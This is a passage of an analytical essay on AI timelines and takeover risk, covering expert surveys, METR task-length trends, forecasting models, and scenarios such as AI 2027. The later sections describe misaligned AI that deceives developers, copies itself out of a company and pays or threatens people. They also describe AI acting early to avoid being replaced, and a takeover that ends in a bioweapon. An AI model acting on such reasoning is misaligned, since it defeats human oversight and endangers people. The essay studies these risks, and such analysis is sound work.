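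Smaller effects came from how the questions were framed and how the answers were combined. Some respondents named the year by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% or 90%, while others gave the chance for fixed years. Sarma and colleagues put the effect of such framing at ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same. Each respondent gave only three points, so analysts have to fit a curve to each person's points and then combine the curves. Both steps involve judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* The combined date also hides a lot of disagreement. For full automation, whether of tasks or of occupations, the middle half of the individual answers ran from about 2045 to after 2120.

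The 5% risk figure seems more reliable than the dates. The organisers asked the question in several ways, and the median answer was always 5% or 10%. The invitation said only that the survey was about the future of AI progress, which reduces the chance that worried people were more likely than others to reply. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

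A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to say in their own words what worried them most about AI. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the answer seems to be no. AI Impacts objects that only 4% of the people invited to that survey responded, against 15% for its own. The two surveys' results are compatible anyway. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction this century, and that more misinformation next year is nearly certain, could easily name misinformation as their biggest worry.

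AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024, but early in 2026 Sarma and colleagues were still using the 2023 round as the latest large survey. Some newer surveys question fewer people in more depth. The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which began in June 2025, spent a median of 44 minutes on each of its first three questionnaires. The safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 gave a median date of 2033 for AGI, defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. That is easier than doing every task, which accounts for some of the fourteen years between 2033 and 2047. Most of the rest probably comes from differences in who was asked and when.

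Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports an autumn 2026 survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This shows how widespread concern has become, but not how soon researchers expect dangerous AI, because people can want a slowdown whether they think dangerous AI is three years away or thirty.

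### Comparing computers with brains

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to calculate when developers could afford enough computation to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much computation that would take, so she compared it with the computation that went into producing intelligence in nature. Her draft report became known as "biological anchors".

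The lowest anchor was the computation a brain does while a person grows up. If a brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a person takes about a billion seconds (32 years) to become a capable adult, the total is 10²⁴ operations. The highest anchor was evolution, at about 10⁴¹ operations for all the nervous systems that led to humans. She put most of her weight on anchors in between, which were based on training an artificial network roughly comparable to a brain. These estimates depended on how long the network would have to work before getting feedback on how well it had done. A network that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, but one that learns to run a company might have to wait months for each lesson, so its training would take far more computation.

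Cotra then projected how quickly chips would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and budgets would grow. Her median date was about 2050.

The method makes the reasoning easy to inspect, but its lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of 10^17. If the computation developers can afford grew tenfold every three years (an invented rate), moving from the lowest anchor to the highest would delay the date by 51 years. The estimated date therefore depends mostly on which anchor a person finds plausible.

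Two years later Cotra brought her median forward to about 2040. She had come to think that a less capable system would be enough, particularly one that could automate AI research, and that training with quick feedback might produce it. Deep learning had also kept improving as developers scaled it up, and none of these reasons involved new information about brains. According to Sarma and colleagues, prediction markets and models based on computing power now give central dates in the 2030s.

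### How long a task AI can finish

Cotra now works at METR, whose measurements are the most closely watched evidence of how fast AI is progressing. METR gives AI models software tasks and compares the results with how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's task length is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

To find it, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for the task length at any success rate p:

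task length = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β describes how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 40 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of 10 hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of about 24 minutes. If β is 0.6, the task length for 80% success drops to 4 hours. An AI described as able to do a week's work may therefore be too unreliable to do a day's work unchecked.

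METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) confirms that the length of tasks the best models could complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The more recent trend is faster. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that the best model in January 2026 could complete tasks of about five hours. She predicted that this would reach 24 hours by the end of the year and gave a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By early March a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached about 12 hours, and she already thought her forecast was much too conservative.

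For METR's latest results, published in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, that is about the level Cotra gave AI a one-in-five chance of exceeding, although the set of tasks has changed since that forecast.

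A working year is about 2,000 hours, or fifty times a working week, so going from one to the other takes 5.6 doublings. If the trend continued at 3.6 months per doubling, AI would get there in about 20 months, in mid-2028. At the older rate of seven months, it would take a little over three years, which is still much sooner than 2047.

This calls for caution, partly because the measurements get worse as tasks get longer. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. Cotra notes that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Difficulty also rises unevenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of 2 minutes. Going from 3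 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive, but it casts less doubt on the recent growth, because above 30 minutes the difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length.

A more serious doubt is whether the tasks are the right kind. Developers can train AI most easily on work that a computer can check, such as code that has to pass tests. METR's new set also includes tasks that need judgement. In one, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to investigate is a large part of research, so AI could become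 superb at coding well before it can run a research programme.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a related criticism by comparing extrapolations of METR's results with figures from OpenAI and Google on the work their own staff do with AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task length was 33 times what OpenAI found in practice and 41 times what Google found.

A factor of 33 is about five doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI in real work would be only about a year and a half behind the extrapolation, if both grow at the same rate. Naam says they don't. OpenAI's real-world figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolation between June and October. If that continues, the delay will keep growing and could become very long. This is only four or five months of data from one company, but it is probably the best evidence against the shortest forecasts.

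### From coding speed to a date

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, tries to predict dates from measurements like these. Its main milestone is the *automated coder*, reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A later milestone, AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, is closer to AGI as defined earlier, though somewhat more demanding than that definition. An automated coder might not be able to take over anything, but it matters because it could speed up the research that leads to systems that can.

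In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had made their earlier forecasts only three months before. They now thought the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months rather than every 5.5. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and he now thought an automated coder would need to complete one-year tasks with 80% reliability, rather than three-year tasks.

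That second change shows a weakness of the method. Nobody knows what task length, if any, corresponds to replacing a company's engineers, and Kokotajlo could cut his requirement by two-thirds after seeing one model. When the group revised its model in August 2026, it gave the most weight to a different measure, how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.

The simple version takes three numbers. Kokotajlo's central guesses were that AI currently makes coding twice as fast, that the excess over 1 (the part of the speed-up that AI adds) doubles every five months, and that full automation corresponds to a speed-up of 20 times. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. That gives a date of spring 2028.

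Changing one number at a time shows which guesses matter:

| Assumption | Months to an automated coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's central guesses | 21 |
| The present speed-up is 1.2 times | 33 |
| The present speed-up is 1.04 times | 44 |
| The excess doubles every 3.5 months | 15 |
| The excess doubles every 10 months | 42 |
| Full automation needs 32 times | 25 |

The 1.04 comes from a METR study that measured speed-ups of between 1.04 and 1.2 times. METR thought these figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest believable value. Using it moves the date by less than two years, because the model assumes that a small advantage soon becomes a large one. The doubling time of 3.5 months is easier to question. It comes from surveys of Anthropic employees, whose estimates of their own speed-up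 rose from 1.25 to 4 times in seven months, after the forecasters corrected for one unusually strong model. The employees may be overestimating, and a doubling time based on seven months may not last for another twenty months.

Kokotajlo was struck that three approaches, based on coding speed, task length and company revenue, gave him almost the same date. This is weaker support than it seems, because he chose the inputs to all three, and the group concedes that its members may have subconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed what they already believed. Sarma and colleagues are similarly encouraged that surveys, markets and models have all moved towards earlier dates, but the people behind these forecasts follow the same news, and many look at the same METR chart.

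The forecasts in the August revision also assume that AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments restrict training or companies agree to slow down, such AI will arrive later than forecast, and the forecasters would not count that as a mistake. An estimate of when it will actually exist has to allow for these slowdowns.

### Why a near median can leave risk in later decades

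A median doesn't show how uncertain a forecast is. Kokotajlo and Lifland have a reputation for expecting AI very soon, but in January 2026 both thought superintelligence could take more than a century. Kokotajlo gave it a 10% chance of existing by 2027 and a 10% chance of not existing until after 2195. Lifland's equivalent dates were 2028 and 2165.

The range has a long tail of late dates because present methods might stop improving, perhaps for lack of suitable training data, and nobody knows how long it would take to find better ones. It can't extend as far in the other direction, since superintelligence can't arrive before today. Lifland and a third forecaster at the group also shift their dates later than the model's output to allow for problems they haven't thought of. For the third forecaster, the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January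 2035, which he lowered to 60% and 80%.

A long tail of possible arrival dates can spread the risk over decades, even if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. Suppose, for illustration, that it has a 50% chance of arriving by 2031, 70% by 2046 and 90% by 2195, and is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. Four-ninths of the risk from arrivals up to 2195 then comes from those after 2031. Someone with this view could think superintelligence slightly more likely than not to exist within five years or so, and still reasonably describe the danger as extending over many decades.

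The tail also affects what the forecaster should think if 2031 passes without superintelligence. Half of the original probability remains, and less than half of that falls before 2046, so the new median comes after 2046, around 2083 if the later arrivals are spread evenly. The median has moved by half a century even though none of the original beliefs were wrong. A forecast with a long tail is supposed to behave this way, though the critics who sometimes mock AI forecasters for receding dates often have a point.

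### How earlier forecasts turned out

In the years after researchers founded the field in 1956, some of them promised human-level AI within a few decades. They were wrong, which is one reason later experts were so cautious.

Recent forecasts have more often underestimated AI progress than overestimated it. Both groups in the 2022 tournament underestimated it, and Cotra's January forecast looked too low within two months.

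Forecasters who made predictions for 2025 did better. Their median answers for five tests related to AI research were mostly accurate, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the same people underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Their median date for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030.

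Correct predictions of test scores are not a good reason to trust the 2030 date. Predicting a score a year ahead mostly requires extending a trend, whereas the date depends on whether high scores lead to the ability to do everything else. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no resolved forecasts to check its AGI dates against. It can't have any until AGI arrives or enough of those dates pass.

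The nearest thing to a test of a short forecast is the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. It described in some detail AI automating its own research during 2027 and becoming superintelligent soon afterwards. Most readers considered it extreme. In August 2026 the group compared the scenario with events and judged that they were moving at roughly 70 to 90% of the predicted pace, up from its estimate of about 65% in April 2026. Some of that increase may not be acceleration, because the group had also dropped some old predictions from the comparison and revised some of its estimates. The group estimated that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%.

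The group is assessing its own predictions here, and it had to decide which ones to count and how to combine them. Naam's comparison is much less favorable. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths implied by the original scenario were more than 110 times those that OpenAI and Google found in their own work. Both assessments could be fair, since one averages over many measures and the other covers only the measure on which the scenario did badly.

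The scenario did worse on politics than on technology. In the scenario, the Chinese government was consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026 and giving them heavy priority in computing power, but the group sees no sign that this has happened. The biggest error was about public attention, which had not risen in a year on the survey chosen to measure it. These errors also matter for the dates, because governments and voters will help decide whether AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.

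## How long a takeover would take once AI can do AI research

In the darker of the two endings of *AI 2027*, AI automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent about a year later, but humanity survives until 2030. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, recounts this timing in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. Some people think a takeover could come within months of automated research, while others think the physical steps alone would take many years.

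Most accounts of a fast takeover describe roughly the same steps. AI companies automate their own research, and AI then improves faster. At least one of the resulting systems is misaligned. It gains resources and influence until it can keep itself running without human cooperation. The takeover would take as long as these steps combined, less any overlap between them. If any step fails, a takeover can't happen this way, although it's debatable whether the last step is necessary.

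### How far the companies have automated research

Christiano wrote in September 2026 that full automation of AI research could take anywhere from several months to several years. He cited a prediction by OpenAI that AI might be capable of it within 18 months. OpenAI's own wording in *Research acceleration* (2026) is more cautious. It sets a goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028, 18 months after the document appeared. This researcher would work under human supervision, which falls somewhat short of full automation.

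OpenAI reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of an agent's running time as a workday. Before June the ratio had been below one. The ratio doesn't measure how much faster research was going, because agents did very little of the high-level planning and people still decided which ideas to pursue. Over the previous six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed had needed a person to intervene at least once.

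OpenAI also said in September that it had built a "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported that agents finished 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, so the intern is presumably rather unreliable on tasks that take days.

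Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the rapid growth is probably more informative than the exact share. Google DeepMind reported in October that it saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. He may have been counting help that the October measurements missed, but he gave no figure for the size of the effect, so the interview is weaker evidence than the October report.

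AI can do a lot of work without making research much faster. Suppose AI does a share f of the work instantly, while people do the rest at their old pace. Research then goes

1/(1 − f)

times as fast. If f is 26%, that is only 1.35 times. At 90% it is 10 times, and at 99% it is 100 times. Most of the acceleration would therefore come at the end, when AI takes over the last few tasks. A lab that sees no speed-up now could see a large one later, or it could wait many years for those last tasks. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

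Choosing what to work on may be one of the parts of AI research that are hard to automate. Three AI researchers discussed this with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September, according to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese account. Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, said AI would have to propose goals, pursue them, judge the results and propose new goals, for a long time and without going off course. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, gave an example of a choice that AI might not have made. When DeepMind was trying to solve intelligence through games, Alec Radford at OpenAI chose to train a model to predict the next word in large amounts of text, which O'Neill attributes to human intuition. Nobody knows whether AI can make choices like that. Even so, all three researchers found it credible that AI would make AI researchers ten times more productive within two years.

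### The feedback loop

Once AI does all the research, better software gives a company more and better AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers can improve the software again. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) calls this a "software intelligence explosion" if it makes AI smarter rapidly, without new chips or data centres.

The loop does not have to speed up. Each doubling of software efficiency (the amount of AI work a company gets from a given amount of computing power) doubles the research labour available. But the easiest improvements come first, so the next doubling needs more research than the last. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If nothing else limits the research, each doubling of efficiency takes

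2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. When r is above 1, this factor is below 1 and progress accelerates. When r is below 1, progress fades. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months:

| Doubling of efficiency | Months needed if r = 2 | Months needed if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 4.2 | 12 |
| Third | 3.0 | 24 |
| Fourth | 2.1 | 48 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 96 |
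| All five | 17 months | 15½ years |

If r is exactly 1, each doubling takes six months. If r stayed at 2 forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than two years. That is impossible, so eventually either r must fall or something else must limit progress. Progress could easily accelerate for a year and then slow down.

Christiano thinks the existing evidence, though very uncertain, suggests that the loop might be strong enough to overcome both diminishing returns and limited computing power. If it is, he writes, the six months after full automation could bring more algorithmic progress than the entire period since the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. He believes this would produce superintelligence.

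Nine years of progress in six months is about eighteen times the average pace. Suppose, for illustration, that efficiency doubled once a year over those nine years. With r = 2, nine doublings fit into six months if the first takes about 1.8 months. Automation would then have to make research 6.5 times faster at the start, and the feedback loop would provide the rest of the speedup. So Christiano's claim requires a large initial jump as well as a strong feedback loop.

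### What could slow the loop

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and OpenAI thinks a shortage of it may hold back progress more as other bottlenecks ease. Suppose the shortage is severe enough that doubling the AI workforce makes research only 41% faster. With r = 2, the doublings would then stay six months apart, so growth would be steady rather than explosive. An r above 1 is therefore enough for explosive growth only if the number of experiments keeps up with the number of researchers.

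Cheaper experiments would help, but small ones can mislead, a problem James Tillman and Tom Davidson of Forethought discuss. Some breakthroughs, including the Transformer, show benefits only at large scale. An automated researcher with a small budget might test such an idea, see no benefit and drop it.

Retraining also slows progress, because a company usually has to train a new model before it benefits from a better algorithm. The AI Futures Project left retraining time out of its forecasts until August 2026, and including it made very fast takeoffs less likely. The fifth doubling in the table takes a month and a half, which would be impossible if each doubling needed a new model that took two months to train. The project's forecasting model still omits the possibility that AI speeds up the design and production of chips. Including that would make very slow takeoffs less likely.

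A lack of good measures or good data could also limit how fast AI improves. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) addresses one critic's argument that AI can only improve on well-defined measures, and that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures AI can't cheat. Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, replies that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, also compared data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because people found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial data. Machine learning researchers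 do this work, so Patel thinks AI could take it over.

The study is good evidence against the claim that progress depends on a fixed stock of human writing. It is less useful for judging progress in skills such as running a business or negotiating, where feedback is slow and depends on human judgement.

Much of the data needed to settle the value of r is inside the AI companies, as Forethought points out, so outsiders rely heavily on judgement. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a conversation in November between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. Erdil gave a chance of around 20% that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. They agreed that this was not a huge difference. Yet Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which shows that someone can expect a slow transition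 and still see about a one-in-five chance of a very fast one.

Lifland thinks the length of the takeoff is closely related to when it starts. If AI automates coding soon, that will have taken less computing power and algorithmic progress than it might have, and the remaining steps will probably take less too. If it doesn't happen soon, research inputs will be growing more slowly, because companies can't keep increasing their chip spending and research staff as fast as they do now. The invented model earlier leaves this out because it uses the same lag for every arrival date. A forecaster who agrees with Lifland should put more risk in both the next few years and the distant future than that model does.

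### Whether the result would be misaligned

Faster progress leads to a takeover only if it produces misaligned systems. Companies train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries different actions and training strengthens those that earn a high score, called the reward. Christiano worries that this could give agents goals that merely correlate with reward. Such an agent might undermine human control, seek power and hide what it has done.

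Misalignment might add no time, since a system could be misaligned before anyone automates research. In *AI 2027*, misalignment develops during the takeoff. Early systems sometimes act against human goals, and later ones have consistent goals of their own. Once AI does all the research, each generation can align the next with its own goals instead of people's.

Automated research could produce better alignment methods, which could prevent a takeover. OpenAI hopes that an automated AI researcher can also do safety research, but it says it can't assume that safety will keep pace. In a November interview reported by Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano gave no single current approach better than a 50% chance of keeping superintelligence under control. He hopes AI will find a solution during the intelligence explosion. But people would need to check that solution while the systems proposing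 it were becoming harder to understand.

A slowdown would allow more time to align AI systems. In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, the leading American company slows down by a few months, switches to a safer way of building AI and ends up with aligned systems. Lifland admits that even in this ending the characters can't be confident that the alignment has worked. He and his colleagues also tried to write a good ending in which alignment needed a much longer slowdown, but couldn't find one that seemed politically realistic.

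Christiano adds that theft could undermine a slowdown, because a rival that had stolen a company's methods could race ahead. According to Constantin, he said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently gained enough access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems to extract most of their algorithmic work. He estimated that fixing the security would take at least months, possibly six to twelve, so a slowdown that began before then might not lengthen the takeoff much.

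### From a data centre to a government

A system could become excellent at AI research and still be incompetent at taking power, because it would get quick feedback in chip design and programming but not in politics or war. Millidge gave a version of this as the most likely reason an intelligence explosion might not have happened by 2036. AI might excel on every test and still fail to carry that performance over from simulation to reality.

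Christiano disagrees. He thinks that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left people with very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. Part of his reasoning, quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is that automation rapidly increases both "the quality and quantity of labor" in AI research. This could produce AI that is much better than people at almost everything, not only AI research. He also expects superintelligence to be good at learning from real-world experience. If so, it could learn how to deal with a suspicious general or a failing power station after leaving the data centre, provided it learned faster than people could react.

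Christiano's scenario also begins with the skills that are easiest to train on computers. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises how a swarm of agents inside an AI company gains effective control of the company and copies itself out. Billions of copies take over internet-dependent infrastructure, then overthrow the US government. Christiano stresses that the timing is very uncertain, but thinks all of this could plausibly happen within 6 to 12 months of the interview. That period includes the intelligence explosion, so the takeover itself would have to be quick.

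The objection about simulation and reality is fairly weak for the first stage, which is mainly hacking and deception, because a computer can check whether a break-in worked. It is much stronger for the last stage, because controlling a country's computers is different from controlling its army, and nobody can practise overthrowing a government thousands of times. A superintelligence might be able to plan around its lack of practice, but people might also notice it while they could still cut the power. Running billions of copies would also require an enormous number of advanced chips, most of which are in data centres whose owners monitor how customers use them.

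In *AI 2027*, people hand over power to the AI systems, so the systems don't need a sudden attack. The company uses them throughout its work, and then the government does too, mainly because they are so capable and perhaps partly because they are persuasive. People still formally approve some decisions. Leaders have little choice, because a country that kept its AI out of important roles would fall behind one that didn't. This route could take years, and officials could stop at many points, but for most of that time there might be no obvious emergency to make them stop.

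### Robots, chips and power

An AI system that has beaten every human rival still depends on people to repair power lines, replace failed chips and make new ones. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo, summarises his view that once AGI exists in data centres, the main obstacle to its influence on the world becomes physical, because it needs robot bodies and infrastructure.

Robots can currently do much less than software can. Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Repairing a chip factory would take far more skill. But progress might be quick. Vedder argues in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that robots will learn as language models did, first by imitating huge numbers of examples and then by reinforcement learning, which robots would do in simulation.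 If he is right, building the robots would take longer than teaching them.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the speed of manufacturing. Suppose an AI-run economy starts with a million capable robots and needs a billion to replace human labour. That takes ten doublings, which is ten years if robots and their factories double in number every year, or two and a half years if they double every three months. An AI that only had to keep its own data centres running might need only 32 million robots, which takes five doublings, or 15 months at the faster rate. These figures are invented, but they show why estimates for this step range from about a year to more than a decade.

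The slower estimates fit past experience better. A new chip factory usually takes years to build and relies on machines, chemicals and spare parts from specialised suppliers in many countries. A superintelligence could design a better factory in an afternoon, but concrete would still have to set, and a delay at one supplier could hold up everything else. But countries have converted factories very quickly in wartime, and a government in an AI race might be as strongly motivated. AI could also direct existing robots, or coach unskilled workers through construction jobs over their phones, while better robots were still being built.

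*AI 2027* is towards the faster end of the range. In its scenario, what Lifland calls an "industrial explosion" begins in 2028, with robots building more robots. By 2030 the AI systems effectively control everything, and they release a biological weapon that kills nearly everyone. They wait until then because they are "not in a rush", as Lifland puts it, and first make extremely sure that they could survive without people. If they killed people too early, the power stations would stop running and the AI systems would shut down.

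Waiting makes sense only if the AI expects its position to improve. A system that expected its developers to discover its goals, or to replace it with a newer model, might act early and accept a high risk of failure. An early attempt would shorten the lag but be easier to defeat, and it might frighten governments into taking the danger seriously.

### Buying or manipulating human help

Those who expect a faster takeover reply that AI could control people without replacing them. People already run the power stations and chip factories, and an AI could pay, deceive or threaten them into carrying on. It could earn or steal money online and hire workers through ordinary-looking companies, and most of those workers would never need to know whom they were working for. Human rulers have always depended on soldiers and workers who could have refused to obey, yet many stayed in power for decades.

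As long as AI depends on people, they can resist it and might overthrow it, so its control would not yet be irreversible, as a takeover in the sense used here has to be. Engineers who discovered what the AI was doing could shut down a power station, and a country that still controlled an essential part of the chip supply could refuse to sell it. But they would have to find out first, then act together before the AI could stop them. That would be hardest where the AI had already made itself useful to the government and the army.

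So buying help could greatly shorten the time to a takeover, but how soon an AI could do without people would depend mostly on industry. Until then, an AI that needs to keep running has a strong reason not to cause human extinction. The irreversible loss of control in Christiano's short-term estimates could therefore come years before the extinction in Hinton's, even if both men were right about the technology.

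In *AI 2027*, for example, the United States and China agree in 2028 to make new chips that can run only AI with the goals the two sides have settled on. The deal seems to end the race, but both countries' AI systems are misaligned, and the chips lock in those systems' goals. People may have lost their last chance to regain control at that point, about two years before they die. If the robots had taken ten years longer to build, people would have lived ten years longer, but their last chance to prevent their deaths could still have been in 2028.

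## Harm that builds up over decades

A takeover needs at least one AI system that seeks power. People could also lose control of their future without such a system, if they handed AI so much of the work of running the world that nobody needed them any more. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known version of this argument. In its scenario, AI improves without any sudden jump, and each firm, ministry or household that replaces a person with AI has a sensible reason for doing so.

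### Why institutions look after people

Economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these systems can't run without people. An employer who cares nothing for the workers still has to pay them enough to turn up, and a government that despises its citizens still needs them to pay taxes and serve in the army. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Kulveit's *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025) argues that we should expect these systems to serve people less well when human thinking stops being useful to them.

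In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Most people can buy things because somebody pays them to work. If AI does the work more cheaply, the money that paid them goes to whoever owns the AI, and firms have less reason to make what ordinary people want. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and people moved into more complex jobs. AI that could do nearly any cognitive task would leave few such jobs.

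Competition would push firms to hand over decisions as well as labour to AI, since a company whose managers check everything is slower than a rival that lets AI decide. People may also stop training for careers they expect AI to take, leaving employers with fewer skilled applicants and more reason to use AI. Wages might not give much warning. In the paper's simplified model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI can do every task.

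Culture depends on people too. A belief that ruins its believers tends to die out with their community, which sets a rough limit on how harmful a culture can become. If AI systems write, recommend and read much of the world's text, an idea could spread among them even if it harmed people. A small early example is Sydney, the volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and some models from other companies now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. This did little harm, so it is evidence that such patterns can spread through AI, but not that they are dangerous.

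### A state that lives on AI output

Governments have often funded schools and extended political rights because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. Governments that rely on oil revenue, in what political scientists call rentier states, need less from their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to put many more governments in the same position.

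An invented country that taxes all income at 40% shows how this might work. National income starts at 100, with 60 from wages and 40 from capital. Over twenty years AI triples national income to 300, but wages halve to 30, and the other 270 goes to the owners of capital, most of which is AI. The government pays benefits to working households, which own no capital.

| | At the start | Twenty years later |
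|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 30 |
| Income from AI and other capital | 40 | 270 |
| Tax revenue | 40 | 120 |
| Share of revenue that comes from wages | 60% | 10% |
| Benefits for working households | 10 | 70 |
| Those households' income after tax and benefits | 46 | 88 |
| Share of their income that comes from benefits | 22% | 80% |

Working households end up nearly twice as well off, and the government might well be popular. But at the start, a general strike would have cost the government at least 60% of its revenue, and probably much more, because the factories would have stopped. After twenty years, it would cost about 10%. These households now depend on the government, which provides four-fifths of their income and could stop paying. If AI also does most of the work of the police and army, a president who cancels an election no longer has to worry about whether soldiers will obey.

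Kulveit and colleagues describe how solving the problem in one area can shift it to another. Taxing AI and sharing the proceeds would solve the economic problem, but it would make everyone rely on the state when the state had less reason to serve them. A government that could shield its citizens from AI propaganda would also have power over what they believe. Companies that had grown rich from AI could spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. A loss of influence in one area would then make it harder to resist losses in the others.

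This shows that harm can spread from one institution to another, but not that it would usually spread faster than people could correct it. Voters who still control their government can use it to restrain companies, and tobacco companies did eventually lose many of their political battles.

If the process stopped there, people would be comfortable but powerless. That would still be an existential catastrophe if they could never regain power. In a worse version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

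The process need not take decades. The invented country's income took twenty years to triple because it grew by 5.6% a year. At 25% a year, it would have tripled in about five. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, expects a fast version. In 2024 he gave an additional 50% chance that people would gradually cede control of the Earth to AGI and die out as a result, perhaps through pollution, resource depletion or war. He placed four-fifths of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050, which would be within Hinton's thirty years.

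### Small harms and a final shock

Slow harm could also end in sudden collapse. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two routes to catastrophe. On the *decisive* route, an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing the world's resources, wipes out humanity or permanently cripples civilisation. On the *accumulative* route, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until another shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

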